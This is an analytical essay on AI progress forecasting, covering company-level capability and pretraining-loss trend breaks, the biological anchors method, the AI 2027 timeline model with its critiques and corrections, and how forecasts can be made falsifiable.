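nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's trend bent in late 2025 and disputes the cause. Separating ECI by company shows that the break of 2024 was really OpenAI's break. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold and took over the frontier, while Anthropic's models went on at their old pace. Anthropic's own twofold speed-up came about a year later. Each company therefore had a single break, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. In this account the cause in both cases is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later at Anthropic.

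This explanation explains two breaks with one cause, including the 2024 break, which came before AI agents could do much research. But Anthropic was already gaining from its later training stages before October 2025. The three Claude Sonnet models with identical pretraining loss went from 130 to 140.5 on the index between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 16 points a year. That is close to METR's estimate of Anthropic's old pace, about 15 points a year (the recent trend of 29 divided by 1.9). nostalgebraist's explanation therefore requires a second, larger round of reinforcement learning in late 2025, and outsiders have little evidence about when that happened.

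Mowshowitz writes that the public models on the same chart could also be read as showing a single jump with Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, and otherwise the old pace of progress. He thinks the points for unreleased internal models rule this out, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) observes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of those internal models share dates with public ones. They are probably versions of the same pretrained model. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

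dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways:

| How the line is drawn | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's own fit | 1.9 times the old slope |
| A jump at Mythos, with a new slope after it | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |
| Mythos left out | 34.8 points a year |

The last line can't continue for long, because Claude's smaller models would be gaining 34.8 points a year against 27 to 29 for the Mythos models and would soon overtake them. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up by learning from Mythos's output. The other redrawn lines support an acceleration but don't settle its size. dprkay's own guess is about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and about 2 times more recently. Some of the steepness may also come from hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned. Another researcher's preferred explanation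 was a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic had redacted.

### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, the error in predicting unseen text before later training stages, show a much sharper break than any capability index. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a hinge to 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

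With thirteen models, there are only eight places to put a break that leaves at least three models on either side. Luck in searching those places can't explain a change this large. The loss stayed near GPT-4's level of about 0.91 for almost three years and has since gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

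The figure of 7.1 is less certain than the break itself. When the old slope is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. A new slope of 0.156 is 4 times an old slope of 0.039, but 10 times an old slope of 0.0156. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on the fit.

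The old slope also fits the years before 2026 badly. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, to GPT-4. That took about a year at most, so the fall was more than three times as fast as METR's line for the whole period. The loss then stayed nearly flat until 2026, so the first half of the hinge averages a quick fall and a long flat stretch. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were a full year apart, the 2026 rate is about twice the rate of that earlier fall.

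In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) would expect a company recovering from a setback to show a standstill followed by a rapid fall. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then apply that backlog of ideas and its accumulated computing power in a few larger runs. gw doesn't insist on this account, but considers it the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

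The measurement could also be partly at fault. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and a real improvement between the two models might not show up on the chart. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to measure with, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape is an artifact. He also objected that OpenAI measured the loss on code, which recent models train on more heavily. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and other material. The choice of material hardly affected his results, which makes the objection about code less serious.

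### A break in loss without a break in ability

Faster-falling loss should lead to faster-rising ability, and the size of the expected effect is easy to estimate. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a loss falling by 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year to the index. Ivanov gives Epoch AI's estimate of the actual frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. Some of GPT-4.5's advantage may have come from later training, so 56 is probably too high, but even half of that would be hard to miss. Neither ECI nor METR's index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break in early 2026.

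Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. According to Techkoll, the explanation is that models differ both in their pretraining loss and in how well they use output tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful. OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 would then have come mostly from better use of output tokens, with pretraining nearly unchanged, and its gains in 2026 more from pretraining.

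Ivanov's study supports the idea of two sources of progress. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. That rise may come from better use of output tokens or from other improvements in training after pretraining. But METR's explanation also requires OpenAI's gains from one source to have slowed at about the same time as its gains from the other increased, so that the index stayed on a straight line. METR has not shown that this happened.

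Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll's report of METR's comparison, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. That fits gw's account, since a company that never stalled has less to recover, but it is also consistent with a smaller speed-up at both companies. The two sets of figures come from different text, so their slopes can't be compared directly.

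Anthropic has the clearer break in the ability index, in late 2025, while OpenAI has the clearer break in loss, in early 2026. If AI assistance had reached both companies at about the same time and sped up everything, the breaks should have appeared in the same measures at both. Different histories at the two companies explain the mismatch more easily, though AI assistance may have contributed to both breaks.

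### What the next models should show

Each account makes a different prediction about models that companies have yet to release:

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| AI is speeding up its own development | Anthropic's pace rises well above 29 index points a year, and other companies that rely on AI speed up too |
| OpenAI is recovering from a stall | OpenAI's loss falls more slowly once the backlog of ideas and chips runs out |
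| Reasoning training reached Anthropic late | Anthropic continues at about 29 points a year, with no further break |
| Mythos was a jump with a smaller change of slope | Models of the same size gain about 25 points a year, and a larger model brings another jump |
| OpenAI's models changed how they gain ability | On tests that limit how much a model can write, scores rise faster from early 2026 |

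OpenAI's loss should give the earliest answer. From 0.76, the time needed to reach 0.70, where Pachocki expects major new abilities, depends on which line continues:

| Rate of fall | Loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | Under 5 months |
| Average from GPT-4 to November 2026 | 0.041 | About 18 months |
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | Almost 3 years |

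A loss of 0.70 by spring 2027 would count against gw's account, unless the backlog was unusually large. A loss still near 0.75 at the end of 2027 would be hard to reconcile with AI speeding up pretraining. Pachocki is betting on the faster outcome, since OpenAI's post suggests that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

Telling the accounts of Anthropic's progress apart will take longer. Slopes of 25 and 29 points a year differ by only 2 points after six months, and in the two cases where an internal and a public model share a date, their scores already differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Self-reinforcing progress would be easier to see. If the pace doubled again to 58 points a year, scores would be about 15 points above the straight line within six months. nostalgebraist's account rules out such a rise, while on Cotra's we should expect one fairly soon.

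Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a chart of loss against training compute, which would help more than another year of dated results. If OpenAI's new models lie on the same line as its old ones, their lower loss comes from bigger training runs, and the break in the trend reflects a decision to spend more. Points below the old line would mean better methods. The chart would not show whether people or AI found those methods, but it would not require choosing a break date, and OpenAI already has the data to draw it.

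## From a trend to a date: models of when advanced AI arrives

Forecasters of advanced AI can't fit their bridge assumption to data because the event hasn't happened yet. The best-known early attempt based the assumption on biology instead.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when we would have "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system, how fast better methods would reduce that number, and how much compute someone could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which someone could afford enough compute to train the system.

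Cotra had price records and budgets to extrapolate, but nobody had ever trained a transformative system, so she had no data on the compute it would need. She took that figure from living things in six different ways, which Epoch AI calls "bioanchors":

| Anchor | Assumption about what training takes |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a human brain performs from birth to age 32 |
| Evolution | As much compute as all evolution since the first neurons |
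| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | A model with the brain's processing power, trained on as much data as scaling laws suggest |

The three neural network anchors differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better. Cotra put 65% of her weight on these three and kept 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

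The anchors are very far apart. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Cotra's central estimate, it does 10²⁴ in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Her figure for evolution is about 10⁴¹. Epoch AI has found that the compute used in training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it takes 24 years to get from the lifetime figure to the evolution figure. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth of the chip supply, it takes 43. A forecaster could therefore know the compute trend exactly and still be wrong by decades. Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took 500 times the lifetime figure. Combining all six anchors, Cotra found a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's post *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten.

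Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought the whole method was a mistake. He made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection is that the compute a mind needs depends on how well its builders understand what they are doing, so the amount the brain uses is very weak evidence of when they will succeed.

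Astral Codex Ten quotes an exercise in which the reader has to build a professional-level Go player with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute but only the knowledge of 2006, when researchers were just starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers. Cotra had assumed that better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years. At that rate, 16 times the compute should make up for about ten years of missing knowledge, but that is hard to believe in this case.

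Cotra's defenders answered that the estimate was a soft upper limit, since somebody would probably find a cheaper method before the brute-force one became affordable. Yudkowsky replied that a distribution centred on 2050 was also a poor upper limit. He expected AI sooner, and had half-seriously given even odds on 2030.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) finds that Cotra was right about scaling and that most of the assumptions her critics attacked have held up. But Alexander no longer considers her date in the 2050s plausible, and he puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold about 100 times the lifetime figure. If models like these are close to transformative, the compute needed for transformative AI was near the bottom of Cotra's range.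 Cotra now forecasts from METR's time horizons.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

The most widely read forecast built on time horizons, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of how AI could take over AI research in 2027 and become far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Their median dates were later than 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

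A separate timeline model, by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, supports the choice of year. Its target is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods works like this:

1. Start with METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work and Lifland chose ten years.
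3. Extend the horizon with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In 45% of the simulated futures the doubling time stays constant, and in another 45% each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
4. Speed everything up as AI begins to help with research.
5. Add a few months for the coder to become cheap and fast.

The model repeats this many times with randomly drawn parameters and so produces a spread of dates.

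Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon to a lower target and adds the forecasters' estimates of the time needed to gain the abilities still missing, such as working in a very large codebase. In their central estimates, the horizon step takes about 18 months and the missing abilities take 24.5, so more than half of the wait comes from judgment about systems that don't exist yet.

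### Infinite after ten doubling times

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time has a large effect on the date. Let the first doubling take T. The next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The time for n doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks to zero, so the total approaches 10T but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings fit within that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at 10T. If T is 4.5 months, this happens 45 months after the start, around the beginning of 2029. For any other fixed percentage reduction, the limit is T divided by the reduction expressed as a fraction.

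This is a finite-time singularity like the one in Roodman's model of the world economy, with his B at about 0.15. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. Here is how long it takes to reach Jurkovic's target of a month and a half, before any help from AI:

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 1 second | 89 months | 39 months |
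| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

In the right-hand column, making the first AI 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by little more than a year.

The same property hides disagreement about the bridge assumption. Lifland's ten years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's month and a half. With a constant doubling time, that difference moves the forecast by 28 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it moves the forecast by less than eight. Two people who disagree sharply about what a superhuman coder has to be able to do can still agree on when it will arrive, because the curve is so steep by then.

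### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* in June 2025. The post reports that the model is insensitive to the starting value and credits a Reddit user who had tried 15 nanoseconds in the real simulation. With that value, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the runs with a constant doubling time moved the median to 2035. The 10% had no stated justification and, unlike most of the other inputs, no range of uncertainty.

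titotal also examined the arguments for a shrinking doubling time. One was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. But if GPT-4 waited seven months for release and newer models wait one, the underlying models came out further apart than the release dates suggest, and real progress was slower than the chart shows. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. titotal doubts this for AI, since there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short jobs than for long ones.

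Many curves also fit METR's eleven data points. titotal fitted two, each with three free parameters, and could hardly tell them apart on past data. One becomes infinite by 2030, and the other reaches a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, endorsing none of them, and read off the date at which each meets the two targets:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
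| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling time continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The forecast in the top row has already failed, and so has the mid-2026 date in the second row, because METR's November 2026 horizon was about a working week even at 50% success. The forecasts in the other rows could still come true.

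The critique also found mismatches between the model and what the team had published. Kokotajlo and Alexander shared a chart to show that new AI systems matched their predicted curve, but the chart did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The chart's original version left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse, and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. They had also assumed the curve's ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that RE-Bench scores were already close to their maximum.

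One criticism exposed a bug. In the model, the pace of research rises smoothly from 1.1 times the unaided pace in 2025 to, in Lifland's version, 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. When titotal extended this curve back to 2022, the pace came out at about 0.6 times the unaided pace, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down.

### The reply

The AI 2027 team replied some months later that they had meant to interpolate only the extra speed that AI adds, from 0.1 to 7.5. In the faulty version, research halfway to the superhuman coder runs at √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06 times the unaided pace. The intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. This fix alone made the median date nine months later. Together with other corrections from titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability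 of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

They apologized for the chart and found another error in it. The code had applied the 15% to the logarithm of the horizon, which made the curve rise too fast in 2025. In August 2025, a commenter in a thread begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, had already compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the chart's value of about four hours for the end of that year. The team pointed out that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so the faulty chart had made their forecast look worse against new data. That is true, but for months people compared new AI systems with a curve that no version of the model had produced.

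The forecasters had a good answer about the starting horizon. They argued that the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the curve would become infinite after some 160 years instead of 45 months. This fixes the problem with the formula, but the date now depends on today's doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks. The forecasters' own range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the date anywhere from 25 to 90 months after the start. Replacing 10% with 8% or 12% moves it to 56 or 38 months. METR's data give some information about the doubling time, while the 10% came from the forecasters' judgment.

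The team kept the shrinking doubling time and wrote that they should have given it more weight. Their main reason was Kwa's argument that the curve must bend upwards to reach an infinite horizon. They added that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between projects better than specialized knowledge does. Both arguments make an eventual bend plausible, but neither shows that it had begun at 15 minutes. Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings should be and expected the bend to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He concluded that the formula was too aggressive for short horizons.

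They also defended modelling, arguing that people have to act on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to spend years at law school. A rough model combined with intuition, they said, is better than intuition alone. They agreed that many different curves fit the data, and they still considered 2027 plausible. A 30% chance is worth planning for. But the claim that 2027 is plausible is weak if it still holds after the median shifts by 27 months, and the details of the model did little to support it.

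### From horizons to uplift

The team's next model, released around the end of 2025, forecast a new milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the reasons were measurements, including METR's new task suite and a doubling time that Kokotajlo now put at 4 months instead of 5.5. He had also cut the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from the forecast.

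By August the team had lost confidence in using the horizon to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the target, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

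Uplift became their favourite, and a simple version of the calculation uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The choice of end point affects the forecast date much less here than it does with horizons. The team's full model puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 32, which adds less than four months. Today's uplift is much harder to estimate. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, from a METR experiment that METR thinks gave too low a figure, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. The same calculation gives spring 2030 starting from 1.04 and September 2027 starting from 4. The new method has therefore moved much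 of the uncertainty from the end point to the starting point, which can at least be measured.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the team found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only mildly encouraging, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and horizons, uplift and revenue all respond to the same improvement in coding agents.

### The move to 2027

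METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before changed the forecasts again. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

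All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the 50% point for this milestone at the end of 2028. They reached the new dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
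| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

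Several of these six estimates rely on the same evidence from Anthropic, such as its staff's reports of their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The last row needs the most caution. The team kept only the small fraction of simulated futures that matched METR's figure. That is the right procedure if the model is sound, but the model gave this outcome only a 4% chance, which is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure of the model and thought that, if it was wrong, a speed-up this large had a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only 29% sure of the model. The team looked for an explanation for the miss but could not settle on one. They also found that the forecasts moved later when they required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

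### Learning or a new yardstick

Kokotajlo's medians have moved in both directions, and so has the event they refer to:

| Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | End of 2029 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
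| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

There is a strong case that the team learned from evidence about the pace of progress. It pushed its dates back in 2025, when evidence for a fast trend was thin, and brought them forward in 2026, when horizons kept doubling about every four months. Each time it published the old and new inputs, and in November it prominently reported that its model had failed. For the two events that appear in more than one forecast under the same definition, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, the dates moved earlier by one to two years.

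In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the changes go in the right direction but should have come months ago. He describes many of them as people "fixing their failure to update previously". He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

But the bridge changed at nearly every step, each time after the team had seen new results. The measure went from horizons to uplift and revenue and then to research taste, and the horizon requirement fell by two thirds because one model was impressive. The horizon measure still gives a later date. This calculation starts from METR's horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, in November 2026, and assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter of it, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reaching Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would then take 7.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each,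 the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2029, or in the summer of 2028 if each doubling is 8% shorter than the last. The team now expects the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher before either date.

Whether events are ahead of the AI 2027 story depends on the measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress at 65% of the story's pace, later revised to about 75%, while the November update puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the story. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would therefore not vindicate the 2025 model, which arrived at that date using a different quantity and had a serious bug.

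It seems that the team has learned that AI is improving faster than it thought, but still doesn't know how to convert this into a date for an event. Replacing a measure that has stopped working is reasonable. Forecasters can show how much the replacement changes the date by publishing the old method's answer, with its old target, beside the new one.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with the work AI does inside the companies that build it. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizons METR would be expected to find, then compared these with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the AI 2027 story were more than 110 times as long as either. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark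 horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's data come from the requests its researchers give to coding agents. As OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained in September, an AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November update, which counts only success without help:

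| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula fits a curve to these rates and converts them into horizons. With each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the March rates give a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The October rates give about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% figures are less secure because they extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table. But they are consistent with Naam's finding that at 80% success OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark forecasts, and their contrast with the 50% figures shows how much his conclusion depends on the success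 level he chose.

Naam responds to the objection that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. A comparison without the index also shows a large gap, since METR's working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing comparable data, and a lead of two doublings would cut a 33-fold gap to about eightfold.

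The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. Researchers sometimes request things that nobody could do or that they have described badly, and better AI will not turn those failures into successes. On METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon falls by half if 10% of requests are impossible and by three quarters if 15% are, and it disappears at 20%. The 50% horizon falls by only a fifth when 10% are impossible. Impossible requests could therefore explain much of Naam's gap at 80% and the slow growth there, but much less of the 18-fold gap at 50%.

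OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in the tasks its researchers give to agents. If people hand over harder work as AI improves, success rates will understate the improvement. Success rates also vary widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

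METR had warned about gaps like this, since it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam's numbers are consistent with METR having measured its tasks correctly, but they show how far off a forecast can be if it treats performance on those tasks as performance on the job. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which at 3.6 months each delays any forecast date by a year and a half. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes, the delay grows too, and a forecaster can't correct for it by shifting the curve a fixed amount.

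Lifland had allowed for some of this in 2025 by requiring a horizon of ten years, so the criticism applies most to Jurkovic's month and a half. The Automated Coder is defined by what a company would give up to keep its AI, which suggests a more direct measure. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents. The question was hypothetical and covered researchers as well as engineers. But the Automated Coder corresponds to an answer of 100% for engineers, and OpenAI could repeat the survey every few months.

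## Testing forecasts on data they have not seen

Forecasters of advanced AI have often changed their measure, their target and their date within a few months, which makes it hard to tell whether they were right. In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. For a forecast to be falsifiable, the forecaster must not be able to reinterpret that observation afterwards.

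### What to write down first

Before the data arrive, the forecaster should write down the quantity, the source that will report it, the date, and the probability. Someone who predicts "a paradigm shift within ten years" has given only the date. In any decade, somebody will call something a paradigm shift, so the forecast can't fail and we learn nothing when it comes true.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey with narrower questions. In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year, and the forecasts will be checked against METR's figure. The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. No instrument measures that, so AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it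 has, under a written definition. The panel could misjudge, but because the institute named it in advance, nobody can later replace it with a more favorable judge.

Even carefully written forecasting questions can turn out to be flawed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. One question gave the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion and asked what it would be at the end of 2025. The OpenAI figure was four months old, and the true total was about $6.4 billion. Another question asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerously persuasive its models are. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers.

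Forecasters leave out the probability more often than any other part of a forecast. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate is excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties, but readers can't tell which these were without probabilities. A common way to grade forecasts that include probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

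Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses are useful even when each one is unlikely. It therefore makes more sense to score the parts of a detailed scenario than to ask whether the whole story came true. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who predicted AGI by 2027. It grades three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also lists in advance the evidence that would change each grade.

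### Two kinds of revision

A forecaster who never revises anything isn't learning. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, pointed out that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failed prediction, and are often right not to. Instead, they change a supporting assumption. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Lakatos called such a change progressive if it predicts something new that turns out to be true, and degenerating if it only explains the failure away.

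When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. From this they calculated where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos used Marxism as his example of degeneration. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in an advanced industrial country, and when it came in Russia, they explained why afterwards. Theodore Modis did something similar when he declared that AI was the milestone he had forecast for 2033 and put the next one at about 2050, which nobody can check for decades.

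Moore's law held up better on later data. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year. He had only a few data points, covering about six years, but he extended the line for ten more years, from about 60 components to 65,000. The most complex chips of 1975 came close to that number.

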